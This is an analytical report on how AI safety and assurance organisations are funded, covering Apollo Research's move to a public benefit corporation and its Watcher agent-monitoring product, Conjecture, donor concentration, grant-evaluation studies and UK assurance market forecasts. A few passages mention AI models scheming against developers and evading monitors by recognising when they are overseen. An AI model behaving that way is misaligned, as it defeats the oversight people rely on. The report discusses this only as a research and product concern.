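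Apollo Research found customers early. Its *18-month update* (2024) reports income from contracts with governments and AI companies as well as donations, and the group tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. On average it had enough money to last nine months, but its leaders spent so much time raising money that their research and management suffered. They wanted donors who would promise at least $1 million a year over the long term, but hadn't found any. They also wanted to pay "less uncompetitive" salaries. In 2023 Apollo had told Manifund's donors that leading AI companies paid two to ten times as much.

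### Apollo becomes a company

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, an American for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It said demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. Apollo also expected the safety of advanced AI to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

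50Y, an American venture firm, led the seed round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and SAIF, which is almost certainly the Safe AI Fund that also backs AISI's Alignment Project. Apollo said investors offered more than it wanted to take, but it didn't publish the size of the round or the company's valuation. We therefore can't estimate, as we could for Geordie, how large Apollo must become to satisfy its investors.

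The new company also had to buy the donor-funded intellectual property that Apollo wanted to transfer from the non-profit, at a price set by an outside firm Apollo hired. The non-profit could then spend the money on its mission. If it had given the work away, the new shareholders would have profited from research they hadn't paid for. The arrangement is sensible, but the price is hard to check. Apollo chose the valuer and hasn't published the valuation, and unfinished safety research has few buyers whose offers could be used for comparison.

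Apollo hasn't decided what will happen to the non-profit. It intends to spend the remaining money on the non-profit's original purposes, for example by supporting research on scheming or policies to prevent humans losing control of AI.

The company set up a separate product team, and donors still pay for part of its governance work and research. In principle, this lets investors fund the tools that can make money while donors fund the work that can't. The split will be harder to maintain if the same researchers are useful for both kinds of work.

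The board's third and sixth seats are "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January, so the first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had one vote in three. If the board grows to six, two mission directors will together hold the same share.

Becoming a PBC may not have hurt Apollo much with investors. A reader of an essay by Apollo's chief executive suggested that PBC status puts investors off. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no investor had seemed to care at the seed stage, and believed the same was true of Theorem Labs. Two young companies are weak evidence, and later investors, with more at stake, may care.

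### Watcher and the San Francisco office

By May 2026 the company had a product called Watcher, which monitors coding agents that write and run software. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes two parts. Watcher Live blocks an agent's unwanted actions as they happen or steers the agent back to its task. Watcher Analyze examines current and past activity so that customers can learn from failures. The customer's security team sets hard limits, and its engineers adjust the rest.

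The monitoring team has a research group that develops monitors and a product group that turns them into tools for customers. The results from customers go back to the researchers. Apollo says it will publish its findings so that AI companies can improve their own monitoring.

Apollo also opened an office in San Francisco, with three staff and a goal of more than ten by the end of the year. It planned another in Washington for June, to meet growing interest from the American government. It was still hiring in London, so the new offices did not mean it was leaving Britain.

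Apollo has also shifted its research from testing whether current models scheme to studying how scheming arises and whether it will get worse as training changes. It says tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. The new research is further from anything a customer could buy, so taking investors' money hasn't turned the whole organisation towards products.

Interpretability no longer seems to have a place at Apollo, however. In December 2024 Apollo wanted a large donor to support an interpretability group outside the AI companies. The May 2026 update describes teams for scheming, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. It is unclear whether a lack of donations caused this.

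### Hobbhahn's argument for AGI safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, explained the reasoning behind the company in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal essay that accompanied the announcement. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do safety research by itself, including projects that would take an expert six months or longer. An "AGI safety product" makes such systems safer and earns a profit.

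The argument depends on whether improving the company's product for customers also reduces the extreme risks from advanced AI. If the two aims are close enough, customers give the company faster and better feedback than other researchers would. If they aren't, Hobbhahn says selling safety products is an "actively bad idea", because the need for profit will pull people away from more useful work.

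Hobbhahn gives two reasons to think the aims can be close enough, and both are assumptions about transfer. One is that AGI will be a more powerful version of today's systems, built in broadly the same way. If so, tools developed now will still work or will be quick to adapt. For example, a monitor that can no longer read a model's reasoning could still examine the code that an agent writes. He accepts that people who think safety depends mainly on new theory should reject his argument.

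The other assumption is that some problems customers have today resemble the dangerous ones. Many companies want to stop an AI agent from leaking private data, and far fewer are trying to detect an agent that schemes against its developer. A good method for monitoring agents might detect both. Strict limits on which files an agent can open protect a company against criminals now and might restrain a misaligned model later.

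Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is the best candidate because it meets both parts of the definition. In a shorter version of the essay, Hobbhahn says many organisations will want to monitor their agents and that better methods will carry over to new kinds of failure. A company could also learn from large amounts of real data, which a research group would struggle to get.

Apollo's research gives some reason to doubt the transfer. An agent that leaks a password by mistake isn't trying to avoid the monitor, whereas a scheming model might be. Apollo expects misbehaviour to become harder to detect as models get better at recognising when someone is overseeing them. A monitor could therefore work well for every paying customer and still miss the failure Apollo most wants to prevent. Keeping researchers in the monitoring team is a reasonable response, but customers may not notice if the product is weak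 at detecting scheming.

### Why Hobbhahn wants investors' money

Hobbhahn also argues that safety work will need far more money as AI does more of it. He imagines systems that design tests, attack models and improve monitors with little human help, and expects one could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. The lower figure is 2.7 times the total of Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo. Hobbhahn wants donors to pay for some of this computing but guesses that venture investors usually move faster.

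Hobbhahn compares AI safety with IT security, which he puts at 5% to 10% of the IT market, though he adds that the share for AI could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy. Even if the market becomes that large, he thinks ordinary companies would start building these tools years too late without help from people worried about extreme risks, because somebody has to create the market first. They would also lack staff who understand the dangers and would tend to respond to failures that had already happened, which would be a serious weakness if a single failure could be catastrophic.

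Much of the essay is about how the plan could go wrong. Hobbhahn shares the critics' worry that safety companies drift, which he calls "getting pulled sideways". AI developers may pay more for simulated tasks for training models than for safety tests. A company may also find too few developers to support it and turn to ordinary businesses, whose needs have little to do with extreme risks. He also worries about his own judgment, because a founder can nearly always find an argument that a profitable detour will help safety later.

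He therefore thinks theoretical research and most work on AI governance should stay in non-profits, or in parts of larger organisations that don't have to make money. Some other safety research could support a small consultancy but would never grow enough for an investor.

The plan's central claim was still a prediction in January 2026. Hobbhahn expected monitoring to have broad demand and to transfer to future systems, but wrote that this "has not yet been verified in practice". Apollo Research later said in a recruitment notice that many organisations were using Watcher and others were enquiring about it. This supports the prediction about demand, though Apollo gave no figures for customers or sales, and a recruitment notice is likely to be optimistic. It doesn't show whether monitoring will transfer, which nobody can settle until more capable systems exist.

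### The objection that monitors mainly help to sell AI

One reader of the essay, who was also considering building monitors, worried that "safety monitors" might mainly make AI reliable enough for businesses to use. This is a version of the earlier objection to tools that make AI more dependable. The reader suggested asking whether an AI company that cared only about profit would build the same product.

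Hobbhahn replied that good monitors probably would make AI more useful, since safety problems hold back some uses. But he thought they were unlikely to speed up the development of the most advanced models, because AI companies already have hundreds of people working full-time on making models more capable, and a monitor built for another purpose would add little to their efforts. He thought that helping other companies' programmers work faster did very little harm. He judged the risk low and the benefits high, and said Apollo had considered the question carefully before choosing monitors.

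The reader answered that the main worry was money. If monitors help businesses use AI, developers can expect higher revenue and will find it easier to raise funds, even if no monitor improves a model directly. Hobbhahn's point about the hundreds of researchers doesn't address this.

How much the objection matters depends on what customers would do without a monitor. A bank that won't use coding agents until it can watch them will buy more AI because of Watcher. A software company that already runs hundreds of agents will mostly get better oversight of them. Watcher's early customers are probably more like the software company, since Apollo said it would begin with organisations at the forefront of building or using agents. The objection will become stronger if Apollo sells to more cautious businesses.

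Another reader thought Hobbhahn worried too much about choosing the right product, because successful start-ups often change direction at least once. A founder could build whatever sells, then return to safety with more money and a larger team. This may be good business advice, but it removes the protection of Hobbhahn's condition. Investors who backed the profitable product would have to agree to spend its earnings on a less profitable one, and the staff hired to build the first product might lack the skills or interest to work on safety.

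### Conjecture's investors came first

Conjecture, another London company, started with venture capital instead of donations. When it launched in April 2022, it said it aimed to "scale alignment research" and named several backers, including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Wellfound, a recruitment website, also lists Ian Hogarth and Jaan Tallinn as investors.

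Critics of Conjecture put its funding in 2022 at roughly $10 million, mostly from commercial investment. That is more than four times what Apollo had raised when it answered questions on Manifund in 2023. So Conjecture got the speed and scale that supporters of venture capital promise, when it had research plans but little to sell.

Conjecture later released Verbalize, an automatic transcription tool, and its main work became what it calls cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI from separate parts that people can understand and predict, using language models sparingly. In *Cognitive Emulation*, the company presents this as a safer alternative to training one extremely powerful model, and also promises to automate real workflows. According to Built In's company profile, *Conjecture*, it has 17 employees and works with large businesses to "supercharge efficiency and productivity".

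By Hobbhahn's test, a transcription tool is hard to defend as a safety product. Cognitive emulation is harder to judge. If it works, businesses would get useful AI that is easier to control, and selling it would advance the safety research. But if customers care only about the time saved, Conjecture could end up as an ordinary automation company. Its founders may have believed in the approach for its own sake, so we can't simply blame investors for the change.

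Apollo's early donors gave it more than two years to do research before it had shareholders. That may have helped it choose a product close to its original subject. But Apollo has been a company for less than a year, and Conjecture for more than four years, so Apollo has had much less time to move away from its original subject.

### Funds and incubators for safety start-ups

The Safe AI Fund invests in young companies that make AI safer or more secure. Its founder is Geoff Ralston, a former president of the American start-up programme Y Combinator. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston says the fund's companies include Lucid Computing, whose technology proves where a customer's AI is running, and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents. He argues that safety must become profitable because donations and regulation can't spread it widely enough.

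He also concedes that profit alone is unlikely to address the most serious dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human survival, and says these need public investment and continued research. Those dangers include Apollo's central subject, so even one of its likely investors has reason to think that shareholders shouldn't be its only source of money.

Macroscopic Ventures and Juniper Ventures, whose market forecast the Social Market Foundation used, joined Apollo's seed round. Apollo doesn't say how much either invested or whether they offer more than money.

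Other programmes help people before they have a company. Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor founded in London, runs one called def/acc for founders building defensive technology. The programme supported TamperSec, which is developing a secure box that detects attempts to tamper with AI chips. TamperSec was based in Germany and expected to move to the San Francisco area, so it is a poor example of a British firm.

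Catalyze Impact ran an incubation programme in London in the winter of 2024–25, open to both companies and non-profits. It says the 11 organisations that took part had mentors, office space and introductions to a network of possible funders. Some had already received money through that network, though Catalyze doesn't say which. Three of the 11 were for-profit companies. At least seven were non-profits or expected to become so, and three of those were open to being for-profit.

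| Backer | What it offers | British organisations backed |
|---|---|---|
| 50Y | Equity, and a start-up programme called 5050 | Apollo |
| Safe AI Fund | Equity for young companies | Apollo, almost certainly |
| Juniper Ventures | Equity | Apollo |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Equity | Apollo |
| Entrepreneur First's def/acc | A programme for new founders | None confirmed |
| Catalyze Impact | Mentors, office space and introductions to funders | Wiser Human, Live Theory, Netholabs and More Light |

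Wiser Human is an example of this route near its start. Its two London-based founders model how AI agents could cause serious harm and test whether safeguards would stop them. They wanted $400,000 to hire researchers and run more tests. Wiser Human was probably going to be a non-profit but was exploring ways to make money, much as Apollo had been in 2023. Catalyze profiled Wiser Human when it was just beginning its work, so the profile doesn't cover whether funding later changed that work.

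Netholabs, also in London, had already become a for-profit company and was looking for investors. It records the brain activity of mice to build computer models of brains. This may matter to AI safety in the long run, but it is far from assurance. This route therefore funds a wider range of work than testing AI for customers.

Founders often have to pick a legal form before they know whether anyone will buy their work. Hobbhahn suggests that a funder pay for six months of exploration and decide afterwards whether the money was an investment or a donation. For example, a team might receive £150,000. If it finds a product and forms a company worth £3 million, the money becomes a 5% stake. If it finds no product and forms a non-profit, the money becomes a donation. Hobbhahn says that def/acc, 5050, Catalyze and Seldon Lab come close to this. The terms would need care, because a team that had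 already received the money could choose whichever form suited it better.

### Dependence on a few donors

All of this relies on a small number of people. When Apollo described its first funding on Manifund, about $1.5 million had come from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from everyone else. The two large funders had given at least 90% of the money.

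There are even fewer independent donors than there appear to be. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) says that twelve people advised on grants worth $19.86 million, but Tallinn provided all the money. He also gave $30,000 for Catalyze in 2023. TamperSec lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Catalyze as separate supporters, though Tallinn had put money into both. He is also an investor in Conjecture, so the company that avoided donors shares a backer with Apollo.

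The Survival and Flourishing Fund has several advisers, and its process favours projects that at least one of them strongly supports, even if the others are lukewarm. This gives an unusual idea a better chance than it would have with a committee that had to agree. But the advisers can't replace the money if Tallinn loses interest or has less to give.

Even a popular group can also lack the money to hire if donors expect each other to give. Apollo told Manifund's users that several funders had assumed somebody else would cover its whole shortfall, or had offered less because they expected others to offer more. Manifund's donors eventually gave about $330,000, which helped pay for three posts that the larger funders hadn't covered.

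Losing a large donor would quickly hurt a group's finances. Suppose a group spends $500,000 a month, gets 60% of that from one donor and has nine months of spending in the bank. If that donor stops giving and nobody replaces it, the group loses $300,000 a month. After five months, its reserves would fall below six months of spending, the minimum Apollo set for itself in 2024, and after fifteen months they would run out. The group would probably have to freeze hiring long before then.

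Selling shares reduces this dependence. Apollo's listed investors don't include Open Philanthropy or Tallinn, and Watcher could bring in income that no donor controls. But investors are unlikely to pay for governance research or for theory that doesn't lead to a product, so that work will still depend on the same few donors. Apollo has also ruled out some of the richest potential funders. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out grants and investments from organisations whose models Apollo tests or expects to test, although Apollo charges them for the testing.

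## Whether funding changes firms or picks firms already going that way

Apollo's donors paid for its research on scheming. They may have influenced what Apollo studied, or they may have found a group that already wanted to study it. The same uncertainty applies to other sources of money. A firm with defence contracts does defence work, but that doesn't show that the contracts changed its direction.

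Funding steers a firm if it leads the firm to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done, and only selects if it goes to firms already doing what the funder wants. The difference matters to a government that wants more safety research. If grants steer firms, the government can offer money for that research and expect security firms to take it up, but if grants only select, the money will mostly enlarge the few groups already doing it.

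### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

Comparing all the winners of a competition with all the losers doesn't show whether funding changes firms, because funders try to pick firms that suit them. Suppose 200 firms bid for defence contracts and 50 win. Two years later, 40 of the winners (80%) earn most of their income from defence, compared with 45 of the 150 losers (30%). The contracts could have had a large effect, or the funder could have picked firms that were already moving towards defence.

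A narrower comparison uses only the 20 winners with the lowest scores and the 20 losers with the highest. These firms were nearly identical when they bid, and a slightly larger budget would have funded some of the losers. If 15 of these winners and 14 of these losers now get most of their income from defence, the contracts made little difference, and most of the 50-point gap came from selection. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. It needs many firms, since a difference of one in 20 could easily be chance, and it is most reliable for firms near the funding cutoff.

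Under this method, a grant also counts as having an effect if it lets a firm build a testing tool that it already wanted to build but couldn't afford. People may not think of this as steering, because the firm's goals stay the same.

### American energy grants

The best-known study of this kind concerns the US Department of Energy, which gives small firms up to $150,000 to show that a new technology works. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found that winning a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell reported a rise from 10% to 19%. The chance of earning any revenue rose from 52% to 63%.

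Each competition had about ten applicants and one or two winners. Officials ranked the applicants, and a separate office decided how many to fund, so the officials couldn't deliberately place a favourite just above the cutoff. In a later report covering more than 4,500 firms, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), Howell found that winning a grant also increased firms' employment by about 19% and their revenue by 15%.

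Howell thinks the money worked by paying for prototypes, which investors could then inspect. Investors had little reason to treat the award itself as a mark of quality, because the officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would succeed. Santoleri et al. support this with evidence from Europe, where firms that received a seal of quality but no money did no better afterwards.

These outcomes don't measure what firms work on. Howell couldn't see how firms spent the grant or which technologies their new patents covered. A firm that won a competition on solar-powered desalination may have kept working on desalination, or used the prototype to raise money for something else.

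Winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, but only if they hadn't changed their business strategy and investors didn't own more than half of the company. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a National Bureau of Economic Research overview of her own work, Howell reports that almost 40% of winners never applied, and that these were disproportionately firms that had raised venture capital. She attributes this to the eligibility rules. The condition on strategy, meant to keep firms on course, seems to have filtered out many that had other options. British grants that forbid changes to a project could have the same effect.

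### US Air Force awards

US Air Force funding is a closer parallel to British defence money. The Air Force has long run competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need. DASA's Open Call worked in much the same way.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared winners and losers in both kinds of competition. Its main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never before won an award from the small-business programme. It followed the firms until January 2023.

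| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning on a specified topic |
|---|---|---|
| A defence contract outside the small-business programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital | Up about 12 points | No clear effect |
| A patent | Up 8.9 points | No gain |
| More awards from the small-business programme | No clear effect | Probably more likely |

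The top row is the best causal evidence in these studies that funding changes what firms do. About one in nine firms that narrowly won an award later got a defence contract they wouldn't otherwise have got. The effect seems to have been even stronger for firms outside aerospace and defence, which suggests that the awards drew some civilian companies into the military market.

But a firm could gain a new customer without taking up a new line of work. The later contract didn't have to involve the technology that won the award, and Howell and colleagues think open awards succeeded partly because firms could adapt something they were already developing for private customers. A software company, for example, could sell the same product to a bank and an air base. The rise in venture capital also suggests that open awards didn't confine firms to defence.

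Their best-known example, Anduril, looks more like selection, because it was founded in 2017 to build military technology. It won an open award in 2019, its first contract with the US government, and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. The award may have helped Anduril grow, but didn't turn it into a defence company.

Winning on a specified topic made firms more likely to win further small awards, though the evidence for this is weaker. It did not make them more likely to sell to the wider military. This is a form of steering, since a firm can come to rely on research awards without ever making a product that anybody uses.

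Open competitions attracted different applicants, more of them from places such as Silicon Valley, so the researchers checked whether that difference explained the results. They looked at 507 firms that had applied to competitions on specified topics before entering an open one. Winning an open award still raised these firms' chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. The rules of a competition therefore seem to matter even when the same firms enter.

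### Evaluations of British grants

The closest British study, *Examining the Innovation Funding Lifecycle* (Bignone, Salter and Baruffaldi, 2026), covers Innovate UK applications from 2017 to 2024, with particular attention to AI startups. It compares applicants that narrowly won grants with those that narrowly missed out. Each £1 of grant was associated with about £1.68 of extra venture funding. The effects on publications, open-source software, research hiring and survival were less clear.

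A public grant may steer a firm indirectly, because it helps the firm raise venture capital from investors who want large returns. That demand pushes companies towards products with thousands of customers. A grant for an assurance method could therefore produce a sales-driven software company, even if Innovate UK did not intend this.

Bignone and colleagues also found a lot of selection before anyone scored an application. AI startups were more likely to apply if they had already raised venture capital, had spun out of a university or had links to Innovate UK's communications. Mindgard fits two of these descriptions. Firms that narrowly lost tended to reapply quickly and often won later, which makes it harder to say what effect a single rejection had.

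*Smart Grants Programme Final Impact Evaluation* (Barrett, 2026), written with the research companies Ipsos and Technopolis, covers £531 million that Innovate UK committed to 1,688 projects. Smart Grants had no set themes, and 41% of the funded firms surveyed said their project involved AI or advanced computing. After the award, research spending rose by 26% among winners and 15% among declined applicants. The evaluators then made a more careful comparison, mainly with declined applicants who had scored at least 70, and attributed an increase of only 7% to the grants, so most of the winners' growth would probably have happened anyway.

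(The technical annex, Ipsos' *Smart Grants Programme Evaluation* (2026), gives 5.4% for research spending and 7.1% for research jobs, while the main report gives 7% and 5%. Somebody seems to have swapped them. Either figure is far below 26%.)

The evaluators estimate that the grants brought in between £298 million and £358 million of extra private investment, or roughly 56p to 67p for each £1 committed. That is well under half of what Bignone and colleagues found. The programmes, methods and periods differ, and a few large funding rounds can change an average a lot, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

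Barrett also asked firms what they would have done without the money. Of the winners, 35% said they would have abandoned the project and 43% said they would have taken longer. Among rejected applicants, about 40% reported giving up and 50% reported carrying on more slowly. These grants mostly paid for work that firms already wanted to do. Firms also valued being able to propose projects that matched their own priorities instead of fitting a theme.

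Some firms did change course during a project, but usually because of what they learned. One had planned to sell software for measuring surgeons' productivity to NHS trusts. After seeing how slowly the NHS buys things, it turned to makers of surgical devices instead. The grant funded the work that led to this change, but Innovate UK didn't ask for it. Another firm, which made aerodynamic testing equipment for cyclists, said that investors mainly wanted a quick consumer launch, which it thought too risky. The grant gave it another way to pay for development. This is one founder's account of how public money can protect a firm from pressure by private investors.

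Innovate UK has since paused Smart Grants, which offered this freedom, while it redesigned its funding to fit the government's industrial strategy, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Innovate UK*). A firm whose project doesn't fit a themed grant has to reshape it or look elsewhere, so themed grants have more scope than open ones both to change firms and to select them.

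Themed competitions have also been evaluated, but the evaluation measured how far projects advanced, not whether funding changed the direction of firms' work. UKRI (2026) reports that projects under its Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund advanced about 2.4 steps on a nine-step technical readiness scale. In the four programmes with comparable data, unsuccessful applicants typically advanced 1.5 steps less than successful ones.

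For defence, the best British source is DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator Growth Impact Report 2025* (2025), prepared by the data company Beauhurst. Of 461 small and medium-sized firms DASA funded, 107 later raised £592 million in equity. Among 205 firms that were young when DASA funded them, average growth rose from 0.91 employees a year before the funding to 1.55 after it. But young firms often hire faster as they get older, and Beauhurst had no comparison group. DASA accepts that the figures can't show its money caused the growth.

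### What carries over to British AI assurance

The finding that early money helps a small firm raise more is the most likely to apply to British assurance firms. It appears in American energy, American defence and British innovation grants, and Bignone and colleagues' data include AI startups. The contrast between open and specified competitions may also apply, since these firms face both kinds.

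The size of the defence effect is a worse guide to Britain. The American military buys far more than the British, so an award there gives a firm access to a much larger market. An American firm that proves itself in one service can also sell to the others, and about half of the later contracts in the Air Force study came from outside the Air Force. A British firm has fewer potential buyers, which could weaken the influence of defence money or leave the firm more dependent on a single buyer.

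A wave-power prototype may be impossible to build without a grant, whereas two engineers can write a basic AI testing tool in a few months. Funding may therefore matter less to an assurance firm at the start, and more once it needs computing time or staff with security clearance.

The biggest gap in these studies is that none recorded whether a firm moved from safety research to security, or from security to compliance. The nearest evidence comes from a study of 22 American universities, described in Howell's overview, in which researchers lost federal funding and some turned to private funders. They published less, especially basic research, and their chance of founding a high-tech startup nearly halved, but they became twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent. Private funders more often claimed the results for themselves. The loss of money and the change of funder happened together,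 so the study doesn't isolate the funder's influence. Still, it is a reason to expect that the source of the money affects how much research people share.

It would be hard to find enough firms for a similar study of British assurance, because only 84 specialise in it. If 20 of them narrowly won an award and 20 narrowly lost, an effect of 11 percentage points would amount to about two firms. Researchers could get a larger sample by including every AI company that applied to Innovate UK or DASA. They could then classify each firm's work from old copies of its website, much as DSIT's researchers used a language model to sort security companies.

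### What happened before and after the money

For now, the best available test is whether a firm changed direction before or after it got the money. If it changed before, the money is less likely to be the cause.

| Firm | Work before the first outside money | Main outside money | Changes before the money or planned by then | Changes after the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advai | Unclear | Defence contracts from 2020, also Innovate UK support | None known | From attacking AI to comparing suppliers' models, and testing for companies |
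| Mindgard | AI security research at Lancaster University | Public support, then venture capital from 2023 | Selling to businesses as well as intelligence organisations | American headquarters and chief executive |
| Apollo Research | Safety research planned | Donations from 2023, customer contracts, then shares in 2026 | Possible move to a for-profit company; monitoring chosen by the time of the share sale | Launch of Watcher, American offices, no visible interpretability team |
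| Conjecture | Alignment research planned | Venture capital by its launch in 2022 | None known | Transcription tool, then automation for businesses |

Mindgard is the clearest case of investors picking a firm rather than changing it. It worked on security before it had investors and still does. Its American headquarters and chief executive came after an American fund invested, but the company had its own reasons to move there because it was seeking American customers.

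Apollo's donors also seem to have selected its research more than they steered it, because they paid for work the founders had already set out to do. The investors' role in its later move into products is less clear. The founders had considered selling audits or tools long before they had shareholders, but Watcher appeared only after the share sale. The investors may have enabled an existing plan, or the prospect of investment may have shaped it.

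A firm may change direction in order to win funding, so a change that comes before the money may still be caused by it. An assurance firm that rewrites its plans to fit Innovate UK's definition of frontier AI has changed course even if its bid fails.

Conjecture comes closest to the pattern critics of venture capital expect, since it raised money for alignment research and then sold a transcription tool. But the business of one of its backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed within months of the launch, and a startup that loses a backer may need revenue whatever its other investors want. There is also no similar firm without venture capital to compare it with.

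Advai changed after its defence contracts, and the Ministry of Defence was the buyer for the AI Model Arena. Any contract directs a firm's work in the narrow sense that the firm has to deliver what it sold. Whether the contracts changed the rest of Advai's business matters more. Advai now also sells testing to companies, but defence money is only one possible cause. The generative AI boom began in late 2022 and gave all four firms new customers at about the same time, so it could explain many of the changes in the table.

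### Which sources steer and which select

The evidence that funding changes firms is strongest for defence money, but it comes from the United States and shows firms gaining a military customer more than changing their technology. In Britain, it isn't yet clear whether defence money changes firms or picks those already moving towards defence work. Advai's history fits both explanations, and DASA's figures have no comparison group.

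Venture capital seems both to pick firms for their existing work and to change them. Investors chose Mindgard for work it was already doing, and may then have affected where it grew and how fast. Conjecture's case suggests that investors can also affect what a firm makes, but the evidence is weak because it is a single case with another plausible cause.

Innovate UK's open grants seem mostly to pick firms that had already chosen their direction, and to pay for projects those firms wanted to do but couldn't afford. The grants probably influence firms' direction mainly later, through the investors they help to attract. Themed grants might steer firms more, but nobody has measured whether they do. Philanthropic funders also seem to have backed a direction Apollo had already chosen, at least for its early research.

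It is too early to judge whether AISI's grants change what recipients work on. AISI funded 60 of the 101 proposals it shortlisted for the Alignment Project. If it kept the reviewers' scores, it could check in two or three years whether the shortlisted applicants who narrowly missed out are still working on alignment.

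## Whether enough customers will pay for assurance without a legal duty

Firms that start with outside funding eventually need customers. If companies buy assurance voluntarily, investors can fund most of the industry, and public grants need only cover shared methods that nobody would develop alone. If companies buy it only when the law requires it, investors are betting on what Parliament or the EU will do, and firms whose services no law requires will need government contracts or donations.

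### Two forecasts for 2035

Two government forecasts seem to favour the investors. In November 2024, DSIT said the market could reach £6.53 billion of gross value added by 2035. Ten months later, the government's roadmap put it at £18.8 billion. Both start from roughly £1 billion in 2024.

Frontier Economics got the lower figure by assuming that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its barriers remained. That works out at about 18.5% a year, compared with 30% for the higher figure. Over eleven years, this difference makes the higher figure nearly three times the lower one.

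The roadmap's figure depends on Britain removing the barriers to widespread use of AI, but the government published no calculation for it. The figure resembles an older estimate, reported by Greenberg in *AI Assurance Tech Could Bring £18M to UK By 2030*, that assurance could bring Britain over £18 billion a year by 2030 (the "M" in the headline is a mistake). That estimate comes from the Social Market Foundation study that forecast an implausible $276 billion in worldwide sales. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the two dates are five years apart.

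Ministers have also been inconsistent about whether the higher figure is a minimum or a maximum. The roadmap forecasts that the market will reach "over" £18.8 billion, while a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament describes it as worth "as much as" £18.8 billion.

The problem with the lower forecast is its age. Contracts Finder dates Frontier's contract to between November 2023 and March 2024, so most of the five years behind the forecast came before companies widely adopted generative AI. A newer forecast could reasonably be higher. The UK government's sector study found that the value added by British AI companies rose by 103% between 2023 and 2024, although the number of companies in the study also rose by 58%. If assurance doubled in one year and then grew by 18.5% a year for ten years, it would reach about £11 billion.

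Still, £18.8 billion is 1.6 times the value of the whole British AI sector in 2024. If assurance grew no faster than the rest of the sector, the sector would have to be worth about £220 billion for assurance to reach that figure. DSIT quotes a prediction that the British AI market will exceed $1 trillion (about £740 billion) by 2035, which would be more than enough but is about 31 times the sector's 2024 revenue.

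The government's reasoning is also partly circular, because it expects assurance to make companies confident enough to use more AI, and wider use of AI to create demand for assurance. CBI and Oliver Wyman's *The Adoption Decade* (2026) lists an unclear business case among the remaining barriers to AI adoption, along with fragmented guidance and shortages of skills and confidence. Assurance may help with confidence, but it can't create a business case for unprofitable uses of AI.

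Neither forecast separates customers who would buy assurance voluntarily from those who would buy it because of a law, so an investor can't learn from either one how large the market would be if lawmakers did nothing.

### What buyers know and why they buy

DSIT's best evidence on buyers is a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules, and 43% said they had a limited understanding of the rules in Britain and abroad.

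Nearly all the business leaders surveyed knew about risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), but fewer knew about bias audits (62%). Only 35% were familiar with red-teaming, which Mindgard sells. That may matter less than it seems, because a company's security team probably knows more about red-teaming than the leader who answered the survey.

Demand for assurance could grow as buyers learn more about it. DSIT estimates that possible spending exceeds current sales by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, but that range is very wide, and the estimate doesn't show that buyers have decided to spend the money.

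DSIT says most buyers of assurance currently want to protect their reputations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, thinks such motives could be enough to get companies to adopt assurance voluntarily. It argues in Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* that assurance can also win customers' trust and show investors that a company has reduced the risk of an expensive failure.

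These are real reasons to buy, but they favour assurance that outsiders can see. A certificate on a website helps a company's reputation even if the test for it was easy to pass. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they looked for familiar brands and certification marks.

A company also has little reason to pay to prevent harm to other people. Suppose a test costs £100,000 a year and checks for a failure that would cause £5 million of harm. The test is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of that failure by at least two percentage points. But if the company would bear only £1 million of the harm, it will want a reduction of at least ten points before it pays. It won't buy a test that lowers the chance by five points, even though society would be better off. A law could close this gap by requiring the test or by making the company compensate everyone it harms.

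### Who pays British firms

DSIT lists financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals among the specialised firms' main customers. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes demand as "real and growing" in safety-critical and highly regulated sectors. techUK represents technology companies and has an incentive to be optimistic, but DSIT's list supports its claim.

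Companies in these industries already have to satisfy regulators. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators that oversee digital services, notes that its members can investigate firms and hold them accountable for how their AI systems operate. DSIT also cites a DRCF study that found that more British buyers were looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when they sought assurance. So a good part of the demand that exists without a British AI law probably comes from other laws.

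It is hard to say how much, because public figures on earnings are limited. DSIT gives the combined value added of the 84 specialists but no company's sales. Small companies can also keep their profit and loss accounts off the public register. The 14 AI security specialists have £68.6 million of revenue, an average of £4.9 million each, though one or two larger firms could account for much of it. None of these figures separates out the customers who bought because a regulator might ask questions.

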